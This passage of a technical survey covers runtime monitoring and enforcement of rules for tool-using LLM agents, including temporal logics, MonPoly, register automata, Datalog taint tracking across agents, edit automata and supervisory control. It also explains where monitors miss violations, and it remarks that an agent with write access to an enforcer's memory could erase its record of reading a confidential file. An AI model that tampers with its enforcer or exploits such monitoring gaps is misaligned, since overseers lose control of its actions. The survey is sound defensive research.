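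The approval software now has to keep the other count. If that software has a bug, the monitor will miss violations of that half of the rule.

Assumptions can also let a monitor reach verdicts that no amount of memory would allow. Normally, a monitor can never report a violation of "every *ask* eventually gets an *approve*". But if the approval software permanently blocks anyone who asks again before getting an answer, then *ask ask* is a certain violation, because no approval can follow. A stronger assumption does not always help, however. Henzinger and Saraç give an example where it rules out the only events that would have let the monitor reach a verdict.

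### What an agent can compute

The same language classes also appear in work on a different question, what an agent of a given design can compute. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves three main equivalences for idealised agents:

- A language model with a fixed context window (the text it can take into account at one time) is equivalent to a finite-state machine.
- An agent that divides tasks into subtasks, with a limited number of steps in each, is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton.
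- If this agent can also look up its own earlier results by labels that never run out, it is equivalent to a Turing machine.

These results concern the set A of traces an agent can produce, and do not determine the language class of its safety rules. A finite-state agent can break the three-count rule with *log approve pay pay*, and the monitor needs its two counters to detect all such violations. A finite-state agent can also always obey the rule, for example by finishing each invoice before starting the next, in which case its traces form the regular language (*log approve pay*)∗.

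The agent's design matters if the agent has to do more than stay within the rule. To log n invoices, then get n approvals, then make n payments, for any n, it has to remember n. Viriyasuthee uses such a pattern, AⁿBⁿCⁿ, to illustrate how an agent can spend less time waiting by starting many slow steps together.

In practice, the limit set by a fixed context window is very high. A window of 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. An agent that can write files also has memory outside the window.

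### Costs compared

When no deterministic stack machine can check a context-free condition, the usual method fills in a table that lists, for every stretch of the trace, the auxiliary symbols that can generate it. Given a rule A → BC, A generates the stretch from i to j if, for some k between them, B generates the stretch from i to k and C generates the stretch from k to j. Trying every k for every stretch takes time proportional to n³ for a trace of n actions.

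Matrix multiplication combines rows and columns in the same way, and Leslie Valiant showed in 1975 how to fill in the table by multiplying matrices. The time to check a trace of n actions therefore grows no faster than the time to multiply two n-by-n matrices. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that multiplies integer matrices in O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations for any γ > 0. For a trace of 10,000 actions, n³ is 10¹² and n^(9/4) is 10⁹, but the algorithm's constant factors are too large for practical use.

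In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Valiant's method for context-free languages therefore cannot get below this exponent through faster matrix multiplication, although a different method might.

The table gives the computational resources needed for whole classes and, in the last two rows, for the approved-plan and three-count rules on their own. The last column assumes a finite-state model of the agent.

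| Class | Example rule | Memory | Time to check a trace of n actions | Can a program always decide whether the agent complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Send nothing after reading a confidential file | A fixed number of states | Proportional to n | Yes |
| Visibly pushdown | Give up permissions in reverse order | A stack | Proportional to n | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | After finding the treasure, return by the same path | A stack | Proportional to n | Yes |
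| Context-free | Return by the same path, with no mark at the turning point | A stack and guesses, or a table of all stretches | At most about n^(9/4) | No |
| Mildly context-sensitive | Follow the approved plan in order | A table of combinations of stretches | Polynomial, with an exponent that depends on the fan-out | No |
| Context-sensitive | Never pay more than approved or approve more than logged | A tape proportional to n | PSPACE-complete, exponential with known methods | No |
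| Computable safety properties | Any safety rule whose violations a program can eventually confirm | Six registers with addition | No general limit | No |
| Approved-plan rule alone | Permits aab#aa but not aab#ab | A queue | Proportional to n | Yes |
| Three-count rule alone | Permits *log approve pay* but not *log pay* | Two counters | Proportional to n | Yes |

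## Theory: conditions about particular objects, amounts and times

The payment rules so far use the same symbol for every payment, so an approval for one supplier also lets the assistant pay another. A careful company would want a rule that, for each payee p, the assistant may pay p only if the manager has approved p.

### Too many names for a finite alphabet

With a fixed list of m payees, the labeller can use separate symbols for each one, such as *approve₁* and *pay₁*, and the rule is regular. The automaton for a single payee needs three states: not approved, approved and violated. For the whole list, the monitor has to track which payees the manager has approved. There are 2ᵐ possible sets of approved payees, and each permits different payments, so the smallest automaton has 2ᵐ + 1 states, including the violated state. With 50 payees that is about 1.1 quadrillion states, although the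 monitor can store the current set in 50 bits.

If new payees can appear at any time, no fixed list is enough. The alphabet becomes infinite, and the Chomsky hierarchy classifies only languages over finite alphabets. Spelling out the names letter by letter in the log would make the alphabet finite again, but the resulting class would be misleading. Among runs with one approval followed by one payment, the rule would permit exactly those of the form *approve* w *pay* w, where w is the same name both times. As with the approved plans, no context-free grammar can generate this set of runs. The rule therefore ranks above the one about giving up permissions in reverse order, even though a monitor only needs to look up each payee in a list of approved names.

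Keeping each name in one piece is more natural. *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* (2026) describes data words, in which every step pairs a label from a finite alphabet with a data value from an infinite set, such as (*approve*, Miller). An ordinary automaton would need a separate transition for every value. Register automata, introduced in the 1990s as "finite-memory automata" (*Synthesis of Data Word Transducers*, 2019), avoid this by adding a fixed number of registers, each holding one data value, to a finite set of states. The basic version can only test whether values are equal, so its registers cannot count like those of Ferrère and colleagues.

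One register is enough for the rule that the assistant may pay only the most recently approved payee. The automaton stores the name at each approval and compares it with the name at each payment. But no fixed number of registers is enough for the original rule. If an automaton has r registers and the manager approves r + 1 payees, at least one of them is in no register. The automaton cannot distinguish this payee from one who was never approved, so it gives the same verdict on both. Allowing infinitely many states would not give a useful theory, because such automata can recognise every language, as *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024) points out.

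### Quantifiers and clocks

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) extends LTL with data, quantifiers and time limits. The rule about payees becomes

G ∀p (*pay*(p) → ONCE *approve*(p))

where ONCE φ holds at a step if φ holds at that step or an earlier one. Amounts can be a second argument:

G ∀p ∀a (*pay*(p, a) → ∃b (a ≤ b ∧ ONCE *approve*(p, b)))

Under this formula, the manager must have approved at least the amount paid. But a payment does not use up an approval, so one approval for 500 euros covers any number of 500-euro payments to the same payee.

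For time limits, every step i has a timestamp τᵢ, and the temporal operators carry an interval I. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, define φ S_I ψ like "since" in LTL, with the extra condition that the step j at which ψ held satisfies τᵢ − τⱼ ∈ I. ONCE_I φ is short for *true* S_I φ. In Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an agent may export an object only with a recent consent:

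G ∀o (*export*(o) → ONCE[0,24] *consent*(o))

The recorded agent runs they studied had no timestamps, so they wrote a short log themselves, with times in hours. They checked it with MonPoly, a monitoring tool for MFOTL. The third column shows what a monitor has to store.

| Hour | Action | Stored consents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *consent*(1) | Object 1, 0 hours old | No violation |
| 12 | *export*(1) | Object 1, 12 hours old | No violation |
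| 48 | *export*(1) | None, because the consent is 48 hours old | Violation |
| 50 | *consent*(1) | Object 1, 0 hours old | No violation |
| 60 | *export*(1) | Object 1, 10 hours old | No violation |

The same five actions in the same order would break no rule if they were one hour apart, so their order does not explain the violation. The interval includes its endpoints, so a consent exactly 24 hours old still counts, although the paper describes the rule as requiring consent less than 24 hours old.

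A rule with a time limit can still define a regular language. If a log about one object contained a *tick* for every hour that passed, an automaton could check the consent rule with 27 states: one for each number of ticks since consent, from 0 to 24, one for having no valid consent and one for a violation. With a tick every millisecond, it would need about 86 million states. No finite-state machine can track an unlimited number of objects, each with its own clock.

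### Sums over a period

Some limits apply to a total. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, extend the logic with operators for sums, counts and averages. Their example is a bank that allows each customer to withdraw at most $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports a violation with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is not a violation because the withdrawals are more than 30 days apart.

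MFOTL works with sets, so two $6,000 withdrawals by Alice would be the same element and count only once. A customer could then evade the limit by always withdrawing the same amount. To prevent this, the formula attaches the step number to each withdrawal.

### What MonPoly can check and what it stores

MonPoly accepts only part of MFOTL. For example, operators that refer to the future need a time limit. The tool can check that a manager approves every published report within six days, because the answer is known after six days at the latest. It cannot check that a manager eventually approves every report.

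Second, every intermediate result must be a finite table. MonPoly searches for values that violate the rule, and the condition "the manager has not approved p" alone holds for infinitely many names. Combined with "the assistant is paying p", it leaves at most the payees of the current step. The way a rule names people can cause the same problem. If a formula asks for a report r and a manager m who did not approve it in time, every possible name for m is an answer. The author of the rule has to ask instead for reports that no manager approved:

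*publish*(r) ∧ ¬F[0,6] ∃m *approve*(m, r)

For each ONCE or "since" in the formula, the monitor keeps a table of data values with their ages. At every step it adds new values with age zero, increases the other ages by the time that has passed, and deletes entries it no longer needs. It therefore deletes old consents from the consent rule's table, but keeps every approved name in the payee rule's table because that rule has no time limit.

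Basin and colleagues proved in 2008 that, for suitable formulas, the amount of stored data is at most polynomial in the number of distinct data values seen so far. It does not otherwise depend on the length of the run, provided that only a limited number of steps share a timestamp. For the payee rule, 100,000 approved payees take 100,000 entries. Any exact monitor's storage must grow in this way, because with m possible payees it has to distinguish 2ᵐ sets of approved payees, which takes at least m bits.

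Such tables can still be practical for large logs. In a case study with Google, researchers split a log of more than 26 billion events into parts and checked them separately with MonPoly. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) gives a computer-checked proof that a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm is correct.

However, like a monitor that progresses rules separately, MonPoly may be late to detect that the assistant can no longer obey two rules at once. Suppose a receipt is due within six days of a payment, but the assistant has since read a confidential file and must not send anything. MonPoly reports a violation only when the assistant sends the receipt or the six days have passed. No program can find all such conflicts in MFOTL, because it would have to decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula can be true.

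### Leaving the data to a solver

Another approach uses LTL for the order of actions and separate constraints for their arguments. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, illustrate it with a company's rules for business trips. An agent must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. For a route from x to y, the first rule is

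¬(*book train*(x, y) ∨ *book flight*(x, y)) W *check distance*(x, y)

The monitor tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The rule on business class becomes a constraint on one argument of the booking:

class = business → *business allowed*(h, x, y)

The right-hand side is true if the history h contains an urgent reason and the information that economy is full. If the agent learns that Chicago is 700 km away and then tries to book business class without an urgent reason, its actions are in the correct order, but the booking action has the wrong argument.

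A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can determine whether any numbers and strings satisfy a set of such constraints, without trying every possible value. It can find a permitted alternative to a proposed booking, such as economy class, and detect constraints that contradict each other. The monitor doesn't need a solver to check a single proposed booking, because it can just insert the booking's values into the constraints.

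Checking order and data separately can miss a dead end. Suppose the agent must make a booking before it finishes, but every remaining ticket violates some constraint on arguments. The residual set for all the rules together is then empty, but the residual set for the LTL part alone still contains continuations with a booking.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this division by also translating the rules about the sequence of calls into first-order logic, so the solver checks the trace and the proposed call together. In one example, a shop's agent may read an order only after looking up the customer by email, and the user ID from that lookup must belong to the order's owner. The owner's name is in the shop's database, not in the agent's earlier calls, so the trace has to include information about the state of the tools as well as the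 calls and their outputs.

The logic can also avoid data altogether. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) evaluate conditions such as "the refund is within the limit" at every action, and the automaton reads only whether each condition is true. With k conditions there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, so the alphabet is finite and ordinary LTLf is enough. For the payee rule, the condition would be "the manager has approved this payee". The program that evaluates it would still have to keep the list of names, so the memory would still grow, but outside the automaton.

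### Following information through several agents

Suppose a company forbids outgoing emails that depend on both untrusted text and confidential data. The sender may have received the text from another agent, which received it from a third. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, handle such chains with Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database research. Their policy engine works on a graph that records which events may have influenced which. The central rules are:

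- Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e)
- Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e′), Tainted(e′)
- Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The second rule is recursive, since it uses the predicate Tainted to define Tainted. Two similar rules define HasSecret, starting from confidential data. Here is an example with three agents:

| Event | Depends directly on | Tainted | HasSecret |
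|---|---|---|---|
| e₁: The mailing agent receives a confidential price list | Neither of the other agents | No | Yes |
| e₂: The research agent receives an untrusted web page | Neither of the other agents | Yes | No |
| e₃: The research agent sends a summary to the office assistant | e₂ | Yes | No |
| e₄: The office assistant sends a draft to the mailing agent | e₃ | Yes | No |
| e₅: The mailing agent tries to send an email outside the company | e₁, e₄ | Yes | Yes |

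The rules derive Deny(e₅), although the mailing agent never saw the web page. A rule without recursion could follow the text only through chains of up to a fixed number of agents. Neither first-order logic nor standard MFOTL can express "a chain of any length". An extension of VeriMon, a formally verified monitor for MFOTL, adds recursive rules about the past.

The Datalog rules remain decidable with recursion, because their evaluation on a finite set of facts always ends. For a fixed policy, it takes polynomial time. Rules may also contain "not", as in "deny a protected call that has no approval", provided that no predicate depends on its own negation. In the example, a monitor can avoid searching the graph again at every action by storing two bits with each event, one for Tainted and one for HasSecret. It computes a new event's bits from the bits of the events it depends on.

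The result is reliable only if the graph is accurate. Nobody can see which parts of its input a language model used, so Palumbo and colleagues assume that each message from a model depends on everything in the history it received. This assumption can block harmless emails, but a missing connection is more dangerous. If the research agent saved its summary in a file and another agent read it, the graph would need an edge from the write to the read, or the Tainted label would be lost.

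For a single agent that always sees its whole history, the assumption makes the graph unnecessary. Every email then depends on all earlier inputs, so two flags are enough, one for untrusted input and one for confidential data. The rule is therefore regular, and a finite automaton with four states plus a rejecting state can check it. The graph becomes useful when agents see different parts of the history.

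Datalog policies of this kind depend only on past events. Xiao and colleagues observe that such policies can require an approval before an action, but not a follow-up action after it. A completion condition needs another mechanism, such as treating the end of the run as an action that the policy can deny.

### When there is no single order

A log puts the actions of all agents into one sequence, but that sequence may be partly arbitrary. If two agents each perform ten actions without communicating, there are 184,756 ways to merge their actions into one log. Palumbo and colleagues therefore record a partial order. Event A comes before event B if the same agent produced A earlier, if A is a message that B's agent received before producing B, or if A is a tool call whose result B used. A also comes before B if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. All other pairs of events are unordered.

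Treating a run as a partial order instead of a single sequence can change whether it breaks the rule against sending after reading. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file at 10:00 and another, which has had no contact with it, sends a newsletter at 10:01. The single sequence is *read send*, which breaks the rule. In the partial order, nothing connects the two events, so a rule about influence permits the newsletter.

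An agent also cannot act on an event before information about it arrives, even if the event is already in the log. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) therefore defines a logic in which an agent's conditions can refer only to events that could have influenced that agent, including the latest such event of another agent. Suppose the manager withdraws an approval at 10:00, the payment agent pays at 10:01, and the message about the withdrawal arrives at 10:02. The payment was correct given the information available to the payment agent. A company that wants to prevent such payments has to make the agent ask for confirmation before it pays.

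Rules with time limits still need clocks, and clocks on different machines often show different times. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. If each clock's maximum error is known, timestamps prove the order of two events only if they differ by more than the sum of the two maximum errors. Under the 24-hour consent rule, if both clocks may be off by up to five minutes, a consent is certainly recent enough only if it appears to be at most 23 hours and 50 minutes old. Records can also arrive late, so the violation at hour 48 is final only once no record of a consent given between hours 24 and 48 can still arrive.

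## Theory: what can be enforced while the agent is acting

A monitor may report an unapproved payment after the money has left the account. To prevent the payment, an enforcer has to intervene before it takes effect. What the enforcer can achieve depends on whether it can halt the agent, hold actions back or insert actions of its own, and on whether there are events it can see but not stop.

### Halting the run

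Schneider studied mechanisms that observe each step just before a program takes it and halt the program if the step would break the rule. In 2000 he proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Let P be the set of traces that such a mechanism lets through. The argument has three steps:

- The mechanism sees a single run, so it has to judge each trace without looking at others. The rule must therefore be a trace property.
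- The mechanism doesn't know what the program will do next, and the program may stop at any moment. If a history h is not in P, the mechanism cannot let it pass in the hope that a later action will repair it. It follows that hc ∉ P for every continuation c.
- The mechanism has to intervene after finitely many steps. If a trace is not in P, some finite prefix of it is not in P either.

Every forbidden trace therefore has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

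The theorem restricts when a violation must become certain but does not restrict the language class. Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states. One of his examples is the condition that a variable always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires unbounded memory. Similarly, a halting mechanism with a queue can enforce the approved-plan rule, which is not even context-free. But no halting mechanism can enforce the regular condition that the assistant close its one open record before the run ends.

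No computer can run some automata with infinitely many states. Suppose an agent may run only programs that eventually stop. Starting any other program is an immediate and irreparable violation, so the rule is a safety property, but no algorithm can recognise all the programs that run forever. Viswanathan, Kim and others therefore later required that the property be computable. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker made this requirement exact in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They expect an enforcer to output only permitted traces and to leave permitted traces unchanged. Halting mechanisms can do this for exactly those safety properties that permit the empty trace and for which a program can decide whether any given finite trace is permitted. This decidability condition is stricter than the one for register monitors with addition, because an enforcer must decide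 before every action.

If several halting mechanisms run side by side and any of them can stop the program, together they enforce all of their rules. An enforcer can also refuse a single action and let the agent try another, such as asking for approval. Schneider points out that this makes no additional rules enforceable, but it is less drastic than ending the run.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the enforcer. An agent with write access to the enforcer's memory could erase the record that it has read a confidential file.

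### Holding actions back

Ligatti and his coauthors proved that enforcers can enforce more than safety properties if they can suppress and insert actions. Such enforcers are modeled as edit automata. For each action the program attempts, an edit automaton either discards it or inserts an action into the output and then processes the attempted action again. To let an action through, it inserts a copy and discards the original.

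Suppose the office assistant moves money between two company accounts with the actions *debit* and *credit*, and a *credit* must immediately follow each *debit*. The permitted finished traces are (*debit credit*)∗. This requirement is not a safety property, because it forbids *debit* alone but permits *debit credit*. A halting mechanism would have to either block all transfers or allow the *debit* and risk the run ending before the *credit*.

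An edit automaton holds the *debit* back and reports success to the assistant. It carries out both actions once the *credit* arrives:

| Step | The assistant attempts | Held back afterwards | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *debit* | *debit* | Nothing |
| 2 | *credit* | Nothing | *debit credit* |
| 3 | *debit* | *debit* | *debit credit* |
| 4 | Nothing, because the run ends | *debit*, which never takes effect | *debit credit* |

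If the assistant had attempted a second *debit* at step 4, no later actions could have made the sequence acceptable, and the automaton would have suppressed everything from then on. Databases use the same idea when they make a transaction's changes visible only after it is complete.

If every run ends, edit automata can enforce any decidable condition that permits the empty trace, including completion conditions and every context-sensitive condition with that property. They need memory to store the actions they hold back, and the amount can grow without limit even for regular conditions. For example, checking that a run is empty or ends with *commit* takes only a few states, but an edit automaton enforcing this condition has to store everything the agent does before it commits.

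Runs that never end are more difficult. Ligatti and colleagues show that an edit automaton can enforce a decidable condition P that permits the empty trace if, for every infinite trace t,

t ∈ P ⟺ infinitely many finite prefixes of t are in P.

They call such conditions infinite renewal properties, and every safety property is one. The requirement that every opened record eventually be closed is not. Consider an assistant that always opens the next record before it closes the previous one:

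open₁ open₂ close₁ open₃ close₂ open₄ close₃ …

Suppose an agent eventually closes every record it opens, but always has at least one record open from the first step on. An automaton that holds back actions until no record is open would wait forever, and no action would ever take effect. Edit automata can enforce only renewal properties, except in one corner case where only a single continuation is still permitted and the automaton can compute it.

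The method works only if the enforcer can convincingly pretend that an action has happened. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, an enforcer cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see how the program uses it and then decide that the email should not have been sent. Actions that depend on time cause a similar problem, since an order to buy shares may go through at a different price ten minutes later. The enforcer may also be unable to insert an action, for instance because it lacks a secret key. A coding agent's actions can often be held back, because the agent can edit a copy of the files until the work is complete. But much of what an office assistant does involves other people, who can respond only to actions that have taken place.

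### When halting does harm

Another of Schneider's examples is a rule for online sales: once a customer has paid, the seller's program may do nothing except provide the service. This is a safety property, and a halting mechanism enforces it by stopping any program that tries to do something else. The customer has then paid and gets nothing, like the person whom the robot helped out of the car and then left in the road, but the rule has not been violated. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

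One remedy is to allow an action only if the enforcer could afterwards bring the run to an acceptable end by itself, for example by refunding the customer. If the agent then attempts something forbidden, the enforcer blocks the attempt and inserts the refund.

Even an edit automaton can act only when the program attempts an action. If the seller's program takes the payment and then does nothing, the refund never happens. The automaton needs a signal, such as a clock tick, to detect that too much time has passed.

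### Events the enforcer cannot prevent

Schneider noted that some safety properties are unenforceable because they depend on events that the enforcer can see but cannot stop, such as clock ticks. For example, a maximum wait of 60 seconds is a safety property, but an enforcer cannot guarantee it because halting the program does not stop the clock. A maximum wait of 60 program steps is enforceable, because the count stops when the program does.

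Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this distinction into the theory in 2012. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and ones that are only observable. Two of their rules show the difference:

- After a *fail*, nobody may log in for three time units. The enforcer can ensure this by blocking every *login* until enough ticks have passed.
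- After a *request*, a *deliver* must follow within three time units. The history *request tick tick tick* is still permitted, so the enforcer has to accept it. If the next event is another *tick*, it breaks the rule, and the enforcer can do nothing about it.

For finite traces, the exact condition is short. Let L be the set of traces that can occur, O the set of events that are only observable, and P a safety property. Then the enforcer can succeed only if

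h ∈ P, o ∈ O and ho ∈ L ⟹ ho ∈ P.

In words, an event that the enforcer cannot prevent must never break the rule. If P permits the empty trace and a program can decide which possible histories are permitted, this condition is also sufficient.

The payment rule passes this test. Only a *pay* can break it, and the enforcer can block that, even though it can't influence when the manager sends an *approve*. The three-count rule fails because it requires that the manager never approve more invoices than the assistant has logged. The manager could send an approval before there is any invoice, and an enforcer that controls only the assistant cannot stop that. If the approval software refuses surplus approvals, they no longer occur in L, and the enforcer only has to block surplus payments.

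A rule can also fail because its author did not consider when events might occur. Basin and colleagues describe a system that must undo its actions in reverse order after a failure before it may continue. The rule is context-free, and a stack machine can enforce it if failures are preventable. If they are not, a second failure may strike halfway through the undoing:

c₁ c₂ *fail* c₂⁻¹ *fail* c₁⁻¹

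The rule as written does not allow a *fail* at that point, so it is unenforceable. It would be enforceable if it permitted further failures during the undoing and required the system to continue from where it was.

### Computing the largest enforceable part

If a rule fails the test, a designer can look for a stricter rule that passes it. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s as supervisory control, a theory Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded for factories and other systems with discrete events. Their supervisor can disable controllable events but cannot force any event. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that keeps breaking down. The supervisor disables *dismantle* until the nth breakdown, then enables it and disables *repair*.

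Among all the stricter rules that a supervisor can enforce, there is always a least restrictive one. To see why, take any two sets of traces that pass the test and combine them. A history in the combined set belongs to at least one of the two, and that set already contains everything that unpreventable events can add to the history. The combined set therefore passes too, and so does the union of all such sets. For a safety property P, this largest set consists of the histories h ∈ P ∩ L such that

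gu ∈ P for every prefix g of h and every u ∈ O∗ with gu ∈ L.

The supervisor thus lets the agent act only as long as no series of unpreventable events could lead to a violation.

For example, suppose an agent moves a database to a new disk. It copies the data, erases the old disk and then tests the new one. The new disk may crash after the agent erases the old one but before the test ends.

| State | Actions the supervisor can disable | Events it cannot prevent | May the run end here? |
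|---|---|---|---|
| Ready (start) | *copy* leads to Copied | None | Yes |
| Copied | *discard* leads to Ready, *erase* leads to Erased | None | No |
| Erased | *test* leads to Ready | *crash* leads to Lost | No |
| Lost | None | None | No, this is the violation |

The algorithm of Ramadge and Wonham works backwards from the violation:

1. It removes Lost, because the data are gone.
2. It removes Erased, because a *crash* there leads to Lost and the supervisor cannot prevent it.
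3. It keeps Copied but disables *erase*, the last point at which the supervisor can still intervene.
4. It checks that the agent can still reach an acceptable end from every remaining state. From Copied it can, by discarding the copy.

The remaining finished traces are (*copy discard*)∗. The data are safe, but the agent can never complete the move. To make the move possible, the company would have to change the procedure so that the agent tests the new disk before erasing the old one.

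The check in step 4 can remove more states. If *discard* did not exist, disabling *erase* would leave the agent stuck in Copied. The algorithm would then remove Copied and disable *copy*, leaving only the empty run. In larger systems, other states may have unpreventable events that lead to a state removed by this check, so the algorithm repeats both checks until nothing changes.

The check guarantees only that some path to an acceptable end exists. That path may depend on an event the supervisor cannot force, such as the manager's approval. The supervisor therefore never leads the agent into a dead end, but the agent may wait forever.

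A supervisor can keep its own record of the history, so it can forbid an action on one visit to a place and allow it on the next. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) describes a learning robot whose supervisor blocks a right turn only if the robot's last action was also a right turn. The robot can still try every action in every place by arriving there in different ways, so the rule does not necessarily prevent it from finding the best route. A stricter rule, which allows a right turn only directly after two moves up, would rule out all right turns in the two lower rows of Chen's grid.

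### When the rule or the agent needs a stack

For regular rules and finite-state systems, a program can always determine whether a rule is enforceable. If the rule is a deterministic automaton, the program checks whether an unpreventable event ever leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. Basin and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata and for LTL formulas. If the formulas include time limits, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it may take memory exponential in the size of the input.

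With stacks, the answer depends on whether the rule or the agent needs one:

| Traces the agent can produce | Rule | Can a program always decide whether the rule is enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Regular | Yes |
| Regular | Deterministic context-free | Yes |
| Regular | Context-free | No |
| Context-free | Regular | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Deterministic context-free | No |

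The second and third rows come from *A note on deciding controllability in pushdown systems* (2006). Basin and colleagues also prove the negative result for context-free rules, even when every action is controllable. The reason is again that no program can decide whether such a rule permits every sequence.

The last two rows come from Masopust's *A Note on Controllability of Deterministic Context-Free Systems*. His proof for the last row uses a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable. The puzzle is to determine, given two numbered lists of words, whether some sequence of numbers spells out the same text from both lists. Masopust constructs an agent whose stack tracks the numbers and a rule whose stack tracks the letters, so that an unpreventable event can break the rule if and only if the puzzle has a solution. An agent that starts sub-agents to any depth can therefore be too complex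 for a general test of stack-based rules. For safety properties, a general test is possible if the agent and the rule are visibly pushdown with the same calls and returns, because the question then reduces to whether one visibly pushdown language contains another.

Finding the largest enforceable part of a deterministic context-free rule is harder than for a regular one, because whether an unpreventable event is dangerous in a given state may depend on the top of the stack. Deleting the whole state would also delete harmless runs that reach it with a different entry on top. In *Extending Supervisory Controller Synthesis to Deterministic Pushdown Automata*, Schmuck, Schneider and colleagues found that an algorithm published in 2008 was too restrictive for this reason. Their own algorithm first splits every state by top entry, then deletes only the dangerous combinations.

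These results describe whole classes of rules, and many individual rules are easy to enforce. For example, the rule against closing more records than the assistant has opened needs a counter, but only a *close* can break it. An enforcer that keeps this count and can block *close* can therefore enforce the rule for any agent.

### Rules that an enforcer can only watch

A monitor can still be useful when enforcement is impossible. It cannot prevent a missed delivery deadline, but it can report one at the fourth tick. Monitors can also contribute something to rules that are not safety properties. Aceto and colleagues rank rules by how much a monitor can guarantee without ever giving a wrong verdict:

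| Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects every violation | The assistant never pays without approval |
| It detects only some violations, but a verdict always remains possible | Failure never occurs, and success eventually does |
| It can never give a verdict | Recoveries occur only a finite number of times |

For the rule in the middle row, the monitor reports the first failure. It cannot detect a run that avoids failure but never reaches success, because success might still come. It also cannot confirm that a run is correct, because a failure may follow the success. For the rule in the last row, the monitor can never tell whether the run satisfies or violates the rule, because after any history the agent may recover infinitely many more times or never again.

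No monitor can both detect every violation and confirm every correct run, unless the rule permits all traces or none. The empty trace is either permitted or forbidden, so the monitor would have to give a verdict on it before the first action. Because the monitor cannot change a verdict once given, that verdict would apply to every run.

### Conditions that compare runs

These mechanisms cannot enforce requirements that are not trace properties. Suppose a confidential file contains a single bit, 0 or 1, and the assistant sends *yes* or *no* to an outsider. One assistant picks its answer at random, which reveals nothing about the bit. Its possible runs are *0 yes*, *0 no*, *1 yes* and *1 no*. Another always answers *yes* for 0 and *no* for 1, which reveals the bit. Its only runs are *0 yes* and *1 no*, and both are also runs of the first assistant. So any rule that judges one trace at a time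 and permits everything the first assistant does must also permit everything the second does.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name hyperproperty for requirements on whole sets of traces. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is a member. The example also shows that blocking actions can create a leak. An enforcer that removed *0 no* and *1 yes* from the first assistant's runs would turn it into the second, which leaks. Safety properties don't have this problem, because removing runs from a system that satisfies one never makes the system violate it.

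According to Schneider, mechanisms said to prevent information flow by watching a run actually enforce a stricter trace property. For example, the rule against sending after a read also blocks harmless messages unrelated to the file.

Kuske and colleagues describe logics that express such requirements directly, by quantifying over runs. A standard example is generalised noninterference:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ (π″ has the public inputs and outputs of π and the secret inputs of π′)

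For any two runs π and π′, there must be a third that looks like π from outside but contains the secrets of π′. If π is *0 yes* and π′ is *1 no*, the formula requires the run *1 yes*, which does not exist for the assistant with fixed answers. The assistant with random answers has every run the formula requires.

The formula depends only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. An assistant that answered *yes* 99% of the time for 0 and 1% of the time for 1 would satisfy it, although the outsider could almost always guess the bit correctly. This matters for language models because they usually generate text by sampling from a probability distribution.

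HyperLTL, the best-known logic for comparing several runs of a system, uses LTL for the comparison, so it cannot match calls with their returns. In 2026, Kuske and colleagues replaced the LTL part with a pushdown automaton that reads several runs in parallel. For finite-state systems, a program can check requirements in this new logic that claim only that certain runs exist. Checking becomes undecidable if a requirement contains even one "for all runs" quantifier, as it already is for context-free trace properties.

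With visibly pushdown automata the limits are less severe. A program can check any requirement that uses only "for all", and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. If a requirement mixes "for all" and "there exists", the result depends on which runs control the stack:

- If only the runs in the first group of quantifiers determine when the automaton adds or removes a stack entry, the problem is decidable. The time may grow as a tower of exponentials, with one level for each group of quantifiers.
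- If a later group determines it, the problem is undecidable. In ∀π ∃π″, for example, π could be any input and π″ a step-by-step record of an ordinary pushdown automaton accepting that input. The formula would then state that the automaton accepts every input, which is undecidable.

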